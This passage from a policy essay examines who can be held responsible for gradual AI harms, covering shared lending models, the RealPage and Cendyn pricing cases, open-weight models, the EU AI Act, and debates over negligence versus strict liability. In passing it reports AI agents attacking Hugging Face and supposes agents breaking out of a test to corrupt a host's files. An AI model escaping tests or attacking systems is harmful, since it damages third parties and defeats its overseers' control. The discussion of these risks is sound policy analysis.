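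Lenders might also adapt the models with data about their own customers. Mistakes from this data would differ between lenders, as the credit officers' mistakes did, so fewer people would be refused by every lender. If all the mistakes came from the lenders' own data, that number would return to about 800. The developer could not correct those mistakes with an update and might not be able to foresee them. But it would be responsible for fewer refusals, since the 5,200 additional refusals in the original example happened because lenders shared models.

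If lenders can switch suppliers quickly, the developer may lose all its power. Suppose the largest developer withdraws its model instead of correcting it, and its customers move to the other two developers in proportion to their shares, which become 60% and 40%. Applicants are then more likely to be assessed by the same model all three times, and the number refused everywhere rises to about 8,500, so withdrawing the model would make the problem worse. Correcting it would work better, because lenders want to find borrowers who will repay. But if the refusals were profitable, lenders might leave any developer that prevented them.

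Displacement is closer to the profitable case. Suppose each of the thousand lenders used to employ twenty credit officers and now employs two. Together they have cut 18,000 jobs, but every model has done what its buyers wanted, so the largest developer has no error to correct. It could make its model worse at the work or charge more for it, but that would give lenders a reason to switch suppliers. Its market share is therefore a reasonable measure of how much its product contributes to the displacement, but not of how much it could prevent.

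### Landlords and hotels that shared software

American courts have dealt with markets in which many competitors relied on one supplier's software. RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used confidential information from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. They also contained rules, known as guardrails, that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

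Renters began filing class actions in late 2022. The suits named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*) and alleged that the companies had conspired to use RealPage's software to raise rents. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case the following January.

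The government relied on the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share confidential information and to use software that aligned their prices. It separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. Alleging agreements allowed the government to treat the landlords' conduct as a whole, so a landlord could not escape liability simply by showing that its own flats were a small part of the market.

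RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The department announced that the company would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and would train its models only on data at least 12 months old. RealPage also had to change features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices, accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government with its case against the landlords. It paid no damages under the settlement, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

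The landlords have paid much more. On 15 October 2026, the court hearing the renters' case approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth about $360 million, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, by the renters' lawyers at Hausfeld. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling companies. Bisnow's *27 Firms Strike Deal In Rent-Fixing Class Action* reported that RealPage and about 20 other landlords were still contesting the claims when the first 27 firms agreed to pay $141 million. In the government's case, the landlord LivCor agreed to a separate $7 million settlement, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Announces $7 Million Settlement with LivCor Over Rent-Pricing Manipulation* (2026). The landlords in the class settlements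 denied wrongdoing, and those settlements did not decide whether they had broken the law.

RealPage had to change its software, while its landlord customers provided most of the money. This division was workable because RealPage could alter the software for everyone at once and the landlords had collected the rent. It also meant that neither RealPage nor its customers were the problem's only owner.

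A similar lawsuit about hotels failed. Visitors to Las Vegas sued Cendyn, which sold pricing software, and several hotel owners who had adopted it at different times over about a decade. Hotels could override the software's recommendations, though the visitors alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate. The visitors did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. On appeal, they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, and argued instead that the separate licences, taken "in the aggregate", had raised room prices.

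Three Ninth Circuit judges rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). They held that a price rise after several competitors choose the same supplier is not enough to show that the licences restrained competition. Cendyn and the hotels won even though the visitors said the software had made rooms more expensive across the Strip.

The RealPage settlements suggest that someone can be held responsible even when many firms contribute to a harm. But gradual loss of control would usually be more like the hotel case, because a thousand firms can replace their staff with the same model without sharing secrets or agreeing on anything. Antitrust law also has an established standard for the harm, loss of competition, whereas no comparable law protects people's general influence over their economy or government.

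Legislators could create one, since they partly decide which deployments are lawful. Rico notes that California and New York have passed their own laws on pricing software. A law on displacement would be much harder to write, because it would have to distinguish harmful automation from the ordinary kind that raises productivity.

### Overlapping duties

Custers and colleagues think that the companies that design, sell and use a complex technology should each be liable for a share of the harm that reflects their influence. Lawyers should stop looking for a single responsible party, because none of these companies has complete control over the technology but many have some. The law would presume that everyone involved was liable unless they proved they had no control at all. Each would pay only its own share, whereas joint and several liability lets the injured party recover the whole loss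 from any one of them.

In the lenders example, suppose each of the 6,000 workers whom all three lenders refused lost $10,000, for a total of $60 million. A court attributes 60% of the loss to the developers' errors and 40% to the lenders' failure to check the models. If the court divides these amounts by market share among the 1,003 developers and lenders, the largest developer owes $18 million and each lender owes $24,000, even though nobody had seemed responsible for the loss.

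Collecting the money would be harder. A worker might have to claim about $1,300 from each of three lenders and the rest from up to three developers, which would hardly be worth a lawyer's time. Custers and colleagues say that procedural law should prevent the cost of suing ten parties from obstructing justice. A class action like the renters' could help.

Custers and colleagues' proposal also covers some systems that work as intended. They describe a self-learning drone that crashes to avoid a passenger aircraft and injures a person on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the drone did what it was supposed to do, so the injured person may have nobody to sue under ordinary rules. They suggest two reasons to make the companies share the cost anyway: all of them could have thought about such situations and taken precautions, and all benefit from the drone.

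Neither reason works as well for displacement. The argument from benefit applies to too many people. Developers and lenders gain from automated credit, but so do borrowers who pay lower interest and anyone whose pension fund owns bank shares, including some of the former credit officers. Charging everyone in proportion to their benefit would look more like a tax than a system of liability.

The argument from prevention has the opposite problem. A lender could have kept its credit officers, but that would barely have affected the decline in people's influence. If responsibility depends on control, the lender's share is tiny, and the shares of all the lenders and developers may add up to much less than the whole harm. Thompson found the same remainder after blaming each person for their own mistakes.

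Custers and colleagues would also extend fiduciary duties, the strict duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, to companies that develop and use AI. This could make a lender more careful not to refuse loans wrongfully. With displacement, however, it is unclear whom the lender should be loyal to. Its shareholders may gain when it dismisses credit officers, and its borrowers may prefer the cheaper service. A duty of loyalty to the public could conflict with the interests of both groups, and a court would have little guidance on how to apply it.

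Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not solve the problem of many hands. They warn that it could discourage innovation and give companies a reason to avoid learning how their systems work, since knowledge can be evidence of control. They saw the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove causation, as a step toward their approach. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal, according to AIhub.

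Their proposal is more promising where it separates the duty to report a risk from the duty to solve it. A lender cannot stop displacement, but it can report how many decisions it has handed to AI and how many its staff still review. A developer can report how much of this work its models do across all its customers. Officials could combine these reports to find a trend that no single company can see, and could check the developers' figures against the lenders'. These duties make sense even when every system works perfectly, because they do not depend on wrongdoing.

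Somebody would still have to read the reports and have the power to act on them. To address the problem of many hands, Thompson proposes appointing overseers whose job is to look for flaws in an organisation's design and recommend changes, so that people will know whom to blame if this work is neglected. He admits that this adds more people, though with more precisely defined jobs. The overseers need to be independent of the people they watch, but they also need detailed knowledge that often comes from working closely with them. This conflict would be acute for AI, because many of the people who best understand the leading models work for the companies that make them.

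Political pressure can also weaken an overseer. Thompson describes how the bipartisan commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended many changes to American institutions but declined to blame individual officials. One of its leaders later explained that naming them would have split the commission apart. A body that depended on the cooperation of developers, banks and ministries could face the same temptation. It might measure people's loss of influence accurately but avoid telling any of these organisations to change what they were doing.

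## Open-weight models and developers who lose control of their product

A developer can report how much work its models do, and correct them for every customer at once, only while customers use them through its servers, and many don't. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can download, run and alter them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could quarantine the model mainly responsible, but it could not have done so if thousands of other people had held copies.

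### What the developer gives up

The developer of an open-weight model is still a cause of what people do with it, by the same rule that made each factory a cause of the dead fish. It is also usually easy to identify, because its name is on the download page. It may even deserve more blame than the developer of a closed model. It can foresee harm just as well, and it released the model knowing that it could not take it back and that other people could remove the safeguards.

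Releasing a model's weights mainly weakens the last meaning of ownership, being in charge. The developer can no longer see who uses the model, withdraw it, or correct the copies that other people hold. In the example of the thousand lenders, the largest developer could cut the number of seasonal workers refused everywhere from about 6,000 to 1,060 with a single update. If its 500 customers ran downloaded copies, each would have to install the corrected version, and if only half did, about 2,200 workers would still be refused everywhere. The developer would keep a good deal of influence, but the correction might not work on copies that lenders had altered.

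Some of the power the developer loses passes to hosting companies. Many firms run open-weight models on rented servers, and the hosting company may keep records and can close an account. It could therefore take responsibility for part of the threat even if the developer could not. Neither can control what someone does with a model on their own hardware.

### How good open-weight models are, and how many people use them

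In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be larger.

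Other measures mostly give longer gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Its researcher Alexander Barry found a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the same ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public questions.

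A lag of several months gives governments and security teams some time to prepare for a dangerous ability before everyone has access to it. The lag makes little difference to displacement, which would take decades.

The number of altered copies is harder to establish. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on its own site, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, and Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Some derivatives are only compressed versions of the original, so the count overstates the number of distinct models, though it also omits every copy that a company has altered and kept private.

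Estimates of use vary even more, because each comes from a service that sees only its own customers. They usually count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes:

- On the data company Databricks' platform, open-weight models' share of business use rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.
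- On a gateway run by the software company Vercel, they handled 56% of tokens in August, as Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports.
- On OpenRouter, which directs requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten busiest models in August had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

People who use a gateway are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model, so these shares may be too high for the whole market. Spending figures, by contrast, understate how much open models are used. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites an earlier Mozilla estimate that open models accounted for 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. Menlo's finding that three developers received 88% of business spending on language models therefore overstates the share of use that those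 three could monitor or stop.

### What two House chairs found

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Andrew Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, for The Record, that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

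Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the House report it reviewed, that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken a law.

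The chairs were worried about China, but their findings also bear on who could own a slow threat. With no contract or payment, Alibaba need not know that Airbnb uses its models, and it could tell an official little about how much customer service they had taken over. Airbnb would know, but other companies that build on a model may not know where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Tracing the results is far harder than finding a piece of telephone equipment.

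Removing a model also takes time. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one it had embedded in a larger system. Six months is short compared with the decades over which people might gradually lose control, but the estimate covered one model at one company, and DoorDash already knew the model was there.

According to Smalley, the report makes 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. The bill of materials would help with any slow threat, since officials cannot measure a trend if they don't know which models companies are running. An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China, but once companies had downloaded it, its developer would have no more power to withdraw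 it than Alibaba has to withdraw Qwen.

### Proving whose model did the harm

To make a developer pay for an injury, the injured person has to show that the developer's model contributed to it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains how this requirement can give a developer that expects lawsuits a reason to publish its model's weights, even when this makes misuse more likely. If a criminal uses a model to attack a company's computers, the developer may have logs of his requests if he went through its servers, but it has none if he downloaded the weights and ran them himself. Without logs, the company will often struggle to prove which model he used.

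Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, compares how this incentive works under two rules. Under strict liability, where care is no defence, the developer gains from making harm difficult to trace and nothing offsets that gain. Under negligence, it gains in the same way, but a court may find that publishing the weights without a good reason was itself careless. An invented example shows the difference:

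| | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100 million | $200 million |
| Chance that victims can prove which model did it | 80% | 10% |
| **Expected bill under strict liability** | **$80 million** | **$20 million** |
| Chance that a court finds the release careless | 0% | 50% |
| **Expected bill under negligence** | **$0** | **$10 million** |

Strict liability makes the more harmful release $60 million cheaper for the developer, while negligence makes it $10 million more expensive. Negligence therefore favours the safer choice only slightly, and a company that expected to earn more than $10 million from publishing the weights would still do so.

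Ramakrishnan points out that courts often accept weaker proof of cause when a defendant has clearly been careless. If that raised the chance of proving a claim over open weights from 10% to 40%, the developer's expected bill under negligence would rise to $40 million. A defender of strict liability could reply that the problem is the rules of proof. If victims could prove their case 80% of the time for both kinds of release, developers under strict liability would expect to pay $160 million for open weights and $80 million for the closed service, which matches the harm. Ramakrishnan's comparison is persuasive as long as open weights remain hard to trace, but less so if courts or legislators can change the rules of proof.

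Courts have sometimes let victims claim against companies according to market share. He cites litigation over DES, a drug whose victims often could not identify the manufacturer. Applying the same rule to open-weight models would be difficult. Hugging Face and Alibaba disagree on how often people have downloaded Qwen. Two models of similar popularity may also differ greatly in how much they help a criminal, whereas one company's DES was much the same as another's.

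Investigators can also identify an open-weight model without the developer's logs. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House chairs cite, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But the banks would still have to show that the model made a difference, since a criminal with other tools might have broken in anyway.

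All this concerns harms with a victim and an attacker. In displacement, nobody would be trying to hide which model an insurer had used, and the insurer could disclose it. The missing logs would still matter, because without them no developer could add up how much work its model had taken over across all the companies that ran it.

### European rules on release and modification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places fewer requirements on some open-weight developers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

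This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Their providers must test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Some of these duties work less well for open-weight models. Protecting weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. Testing before release matters more, because the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model afterwards.

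The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems more generally, as opposed to the models inside them, unless the systems are high-risk, do something the Act bans or fall under its transparency rules.

Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a model described as open does not qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires very large users to obtain separate permission. According to the House chairs, some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so developers using them would probably have to meet the full set of duties. It is unclear how European officials could make them do so.

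Under the same guidelines, somebody who alters a model becomes its provider, as a rule of thumb, if the alteration takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only its changes. For a model at the Act's threshold, a third is more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost several million dollars on rented chips. But the House chairs say that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model, and that sum buys roughly a thousandth as much computation. A person could therefore make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider, and the original developer would have no access to the altered copy.

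Computation is easy to count, and under the rule, thousands of people who make small adjustments avoid paperwork meant for large developers. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much an adjustment changes the danger.

The Act does more to identify who is responsible when a model is built into a sensitive product. A lender that turns a general-purpose system into one that assesses people's creditworthiness will count as the provider of a high-risk system once those rules apply, even if it downloaded the model for free. The lender will then have a duty to check its own system, but nobody will have a duty to examine the combined effects of all the lenders' systems.

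The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds a model covered by this exclusion into something it sells, a person injured by a defect in the model can claim against the manufacturer but not against the developer, who knows the most about how the model was trained.

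Ramakrishnan finds a similar boundary in American law. Products liability applies to commercial distribution, so it almost certainly does not cover a developer that publishes weights with no commercial motive. It arguably does cover one that gives a model away to increase demand for something else it sells. Alibaba, which promotes Qwen through its cloud business, might be in that position. Negligence could apply in either case, unless a court made an exception for open release.

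### What openness is good for

Publishing a model's weights shifts power over it from the developer to other people. Researchers can test an open-weight model as often as they like, examine its internal workings and repeat one another's experiments years later, when a company might have withdrawn a closed model or changed it without notice. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 papers that studied only one family of language models used an open-weight one, and 87% of those that covered several families included at least one. Much of what the public knows about how language models behave therefore depends on developers having released weights.

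This scrutiny has limits. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can study what such a model does but may be unable to find out why. They also cannot see what happens after a company puts a model to work, where most of the evidence of displacement would be.

Openness also makes people less dependent on a few suppliers. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. He also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal. A company that holds a copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or falls out with the company's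 government. The developer's inability to withdraw the model protects these users, although it is a weakness when the model is dangerous.

Defenders also have reasons to want open weights. A hospital's security team can run a downloaded model on its own network to look for flaws without sending its code or patients' records to another company. It may also lack access to the most capable closed models. In September 2026, according to the House chairs, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model gave both ordinary security teams and criminals an ability that only selected organisations had been able to use. Which group gains more probably depends on how fast defenders can repair the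 flaws they find, and a hospital with old equipment and two technicians may be slow to do so.

### Whether a few strong owners would be safer

If every model ran on its developer's servers, somebody able to act would be much easier to find. Suppose three companies supplied nearly all of an economy's AI in this way. They could monitor use, correct errors everywhere at once and cut off a dangerous customer. They would be well placed to own the threat of faulty or escaping models.

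If a few developers supplied most AI, they would also have great power over everyone else. A company that had dismissed its claims staff could not easily refuse a supplier's new price or terms, because it would have nobody left to do the work. A government that ran its tax office, courts and police on the same three suppliers' models would need the cooperation of the suppliers' managers more than that of its own officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments heed people partly because they need so many of them. Concentration among a few developers could therefore weaken people's influence even if every model obeyed its developer perfectly.

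For most people, the result would be much the same as a loss of human control. They would be less able to steer the institutions they live under, and would find that ability hard to regain. One could object that humans would still be in control, since the managers of the three companies are human. That objection is partly right, and the remedies do differ, because competition law can break up a company but can't make people's work valuable again.

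Open-weight models reduce the danger of dependence on suppliers by giving customers and governments alternatives, but they do not restore the need for human labour. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with a free model employs as few people as one that pays for a model to do the work. Because the free model is cheaper, more insurers may be able to replace their staff sooner.

Releasing a model's weights also doesn't necessarily spread influence widely. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* counted open-weight use in papers on a single model family, and Chinese models accounted for about 60% of it. Qwen alone is the starting point for a great many derivatives. If the thousand lenders all ran copies of one open-weight model, they would refuse the same people, as they would with a single closed supplier, but nobody could correct the mistake for all of them at once.

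A regulator can supervise three companies more easily than a million downloaded copies of a model, which is an advantage of concentration. But the regulator has to be able to refuse the companies something they want, and this would be hard for a government whose own offices could not operate without their models.

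## Whether liability can reach gradual harm

The main attraction of the American proposals to make developers liable for what they build is that anyone the developers have injured can sue, and no official has to understand the models first. Injured people could do this even where a government depends on three developers and may hesitate to confront them.

A negligence claim over gradual loss of control can fail at any of five steps: a recognised injury, a duty of care, a breach, causation and a remedy. The steps where it is weakest depend on whether the claim concerns escape, accumulation or displacement.

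### Three lawsuits

Suppose three plaintiffs sue the same AI developer in an American court. A hosting company sues because the developer's agents broke out of a test and corrupted its customers' files. A town sues because eight years of harm left it unable to cope with a flood. Criminals had used AI to steal from its charities, a faulty model had scrambled its hospital's records, and false stories had driven out its election staff. A former claims adjuster sues because her employer replaced her department with a model that worked perfectly. She now earns less, and she believes that employers and politicians pay less attention to people like her.

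| Step | Escape (hosting company) | Accumulation (town) | Displacement (adjuster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised injury | Corrupted files and repair bills | Some separate incidents, but not weakened resilience | Lost wages at most, and not lost influence |
| Duty | Probably | Doubtful where the loss is only financial | Almost certainly none |
| Breach | Arguable from the developer's records | Different in each incident | None if the model worked as intended |
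| Causation | Often traceable through logs | Several models, several criminals and a flood | Many developers and employers |
| Remedy | Damages | Damages for separate incidents | Money cannot restore influence |

The hosting company has by far the strongest case. Much like Hugging Face, it has server records, a date and a developer whose staff had seen earlier warnings. If the attack closed 40,000 of its customers' online shops for a week and each lost $2,000 in sales, the shops would lose $80 million in total, but most could not recover their losses from the developer. Those losses would be purely economic, meaning that they did not follow from damage to the claimant's body or property, and Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid such losses only in narrow circumstances.

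Judges keep this duty narrow because financial losses can spread almost without limit. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled on a gas leak near Los Angeles that had lasted about four months. Thousands of residents had moved out, and local businesses had lost customers. The court held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty to guard against purely financial losses, even foreseeable ones.

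Ramakrishnan thinks courts should widen the duty where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. At present, if a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have nobody to sue for negligence. His change would help many victims of escape but not the adjuster, because doing somebody's job more cheaply is neither a crime nor a civil wrong.

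Courts have long held that causing a loss through honest competition is not a legal wrong. In 1410 the masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a rival teacher whose competition had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12, and they lost for this reason. The adjuster's employer could defend her dismissal in much the same way, and her claim against the developer is even weaker because she never worked for it.

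No tort protects her share of influence over her society. A federal court would probably refuse to hear that part of her claim, because everyone shares the loss and a plaintiff needs an injury of her own. A state government might try public nuisance, a claim that someone has unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. This is the closest existing law comes to a claim for collective harm, and a court can order the defendant to repair the damage. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling prescription opioids. A right to influence one's economy is even further from the rights nuisance law traditionally protects.

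The town could bring separate claims for some of the robberies and for the hospital's records. It would struggle to recover damages for the extra harm of suffering all these failures before the flood, because no defendant caused the combination, and some may have contributed only one careless act years earlier.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

Much of the legal debate about AI concerns only the breach of duty. Houston law professor Gabriel Weil would make developers strictly liable, as companies that use explosives already are, so that victims wouldn't have to prove a breach. He argues for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, and in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026.

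Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse, to charge companies for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A company cannot lose more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, ordinary damages give it little reason to avoid an even larger one.

Suppose a release has one chance in 10,000 of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. It also has one chance in ten of causing a related $200 million accident, which the developer could afford to pay for. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe that it would otherwise not pay for.

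The punitive award in this example is five times the compensation. If the smaller accident had cost $20 million, the same award would be fifty times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards above a single-digit multiple would seldom be constitutional. Weil's method also works only if a catastrophe has smaller versions that courts recognise as injuries. Escape has such versions, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In the case of displacement, if a court awarded the adjuster no compensation, it would have nothing to add punitive damages to.

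### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to a general rule of strict liability, mainly because developers do not collect most of the benefits of what they release. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal money from a digital wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim even though its model had only taught programming well. A developer that paid for every harm but received only part of the benefit would make its models refuse too often, for instance when people asked about safe doses of medicine.

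Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits and leave liability to deal with the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model said about medicine, because the developer would receive the same subsidy whether the model answered medical questions or refused. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer could do that, and running one would take great expertise. This reply is convincing for a product with as many uses as a language model, but it matters less for a model with one dangerous ability and few others.

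Legislators could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. American courts have generally applied the existing rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and under a leading summary of the law it does not cover activities in common use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone could sensibly decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself clearly seems to qualify, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is harder to classify. He thinks a judge would end up weighing the risk the ability created against the reasons for releasing it, which is how negligence already works.

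The adjuster's claim would fail under either side's rule. The common-law rule for abnormally dangerous activities would spare her from proving carelessness, but it covers physical harm to people and property, so she would still have no recognised injury and no duty owed to her. The argument about benefits also counts against her, because the insurer's customers may be paying less for the same cover.

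### Behaviour that nobody could predict

The standard economic argument for strict liability is that it affects how much people do a risky activity as well as how carefully they do it. A truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery exposes more pedestrians to danger, but if he drives carefully, no court will find him negligent for the extra distance. Strict liability would make him pay for any accident, so he would take the longer route only if he valued the view more than the extra risk.

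Weil argues in his 2026 manuscript that releasing a frontier model raises the same difficulty. Some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no precaution would have worked, he says, a court cannot find that the developer should have taken one, so the negligence claim fails.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misunderstands negligence. A court can find a company careless for releasing a product at all if the remaining risk was too great. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for a case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead say they took reasonable care, as OpenAI did in the lawsuit brought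 by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. He thinks a developer that admitted releasing a model it could not make safe would invite punitive damages.

He is probably right about how a jury would react to a model that encouraged a child to kill himself or stole someone's savings. The fact that developers have not defended themselves by calling the harm unpredictable is weaker evidence, because many of the early lawsuits concern conversations with vulnerable users, a danger developers already knew about. A developer whose agents caused harm in an entirely new way might try that defence, and judges can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

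The harm from displacement is predictable, since Kulveit and colleagues and others have described it in detail. It comes from the total amount of AI that people use, even though each sale may be made carefully. In economic theory, strict liability should have its greatest advantage here, because it would make developers take account of how much they sell as well as how carefully they make it. But the rule can only make them pay for injuries that courts recognise.

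### Showing that carelessness made the difference

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury, which is harder than proving that the defendant's product caused it. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice, and the victim shows that the developer skipped a safety test. The developer can reply that the test would have found nothing, so the model would have gone on sale unchanged. Weil argues that AI models are too opaque for most victims to refute this, and that under strict liability they wouldn't have to.

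Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company fails to warn customers about a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that the dose was negligent because it increased the chance of such an illness, and that when such an illness followed, this was enough for a court to find that the overdose had caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain had not tried to rescue a sailor who fell overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court made the shipowner pay full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

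Judges tend to require less proof of causation when the defendant's conduct was worse. Ramakrishnan therefore warns that strict liability could backfire. If plaintiffs no longer had to present evidence of carelessness, judges might lose their reason to be lenient and dismiss more cases for lack of proof of causation, though he calls this speculative.

His argument is the stronger one when the injury is clear and the developer was careless. But most of these exceptions depend on a finding that the defendant did something wrong. The adjuster can't point to a test the developer skipped, so a court has no reason to give her the benefit of the doubt about how much one model contributed to a national trend.

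### A company with only $5 billion to lose

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes, and so the prospect of owing them does not fully deter it. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer whose assets are worth $5 billion and whose model could cause $200 billion in harm. It can spend nothing on safety or choose one of three programmes. Under strict liability, the figures work out as follows:

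| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Company's expected payment | Spending plus payment | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | **$60 million** | $2 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

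The company does best by spending $10 million. Spending $50 million would save society $1 billion, but it would cost the company another $40 million and reduce its expected payment by only $25 million. In a disaster the company would lose all its assets, which equal only a fortieth of the harm.

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays no damages even if the disaster happens, so it has an extra reason to take care. If the company knew that courts would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, it would choose that programme, because $50 million is less than $60 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million programme.

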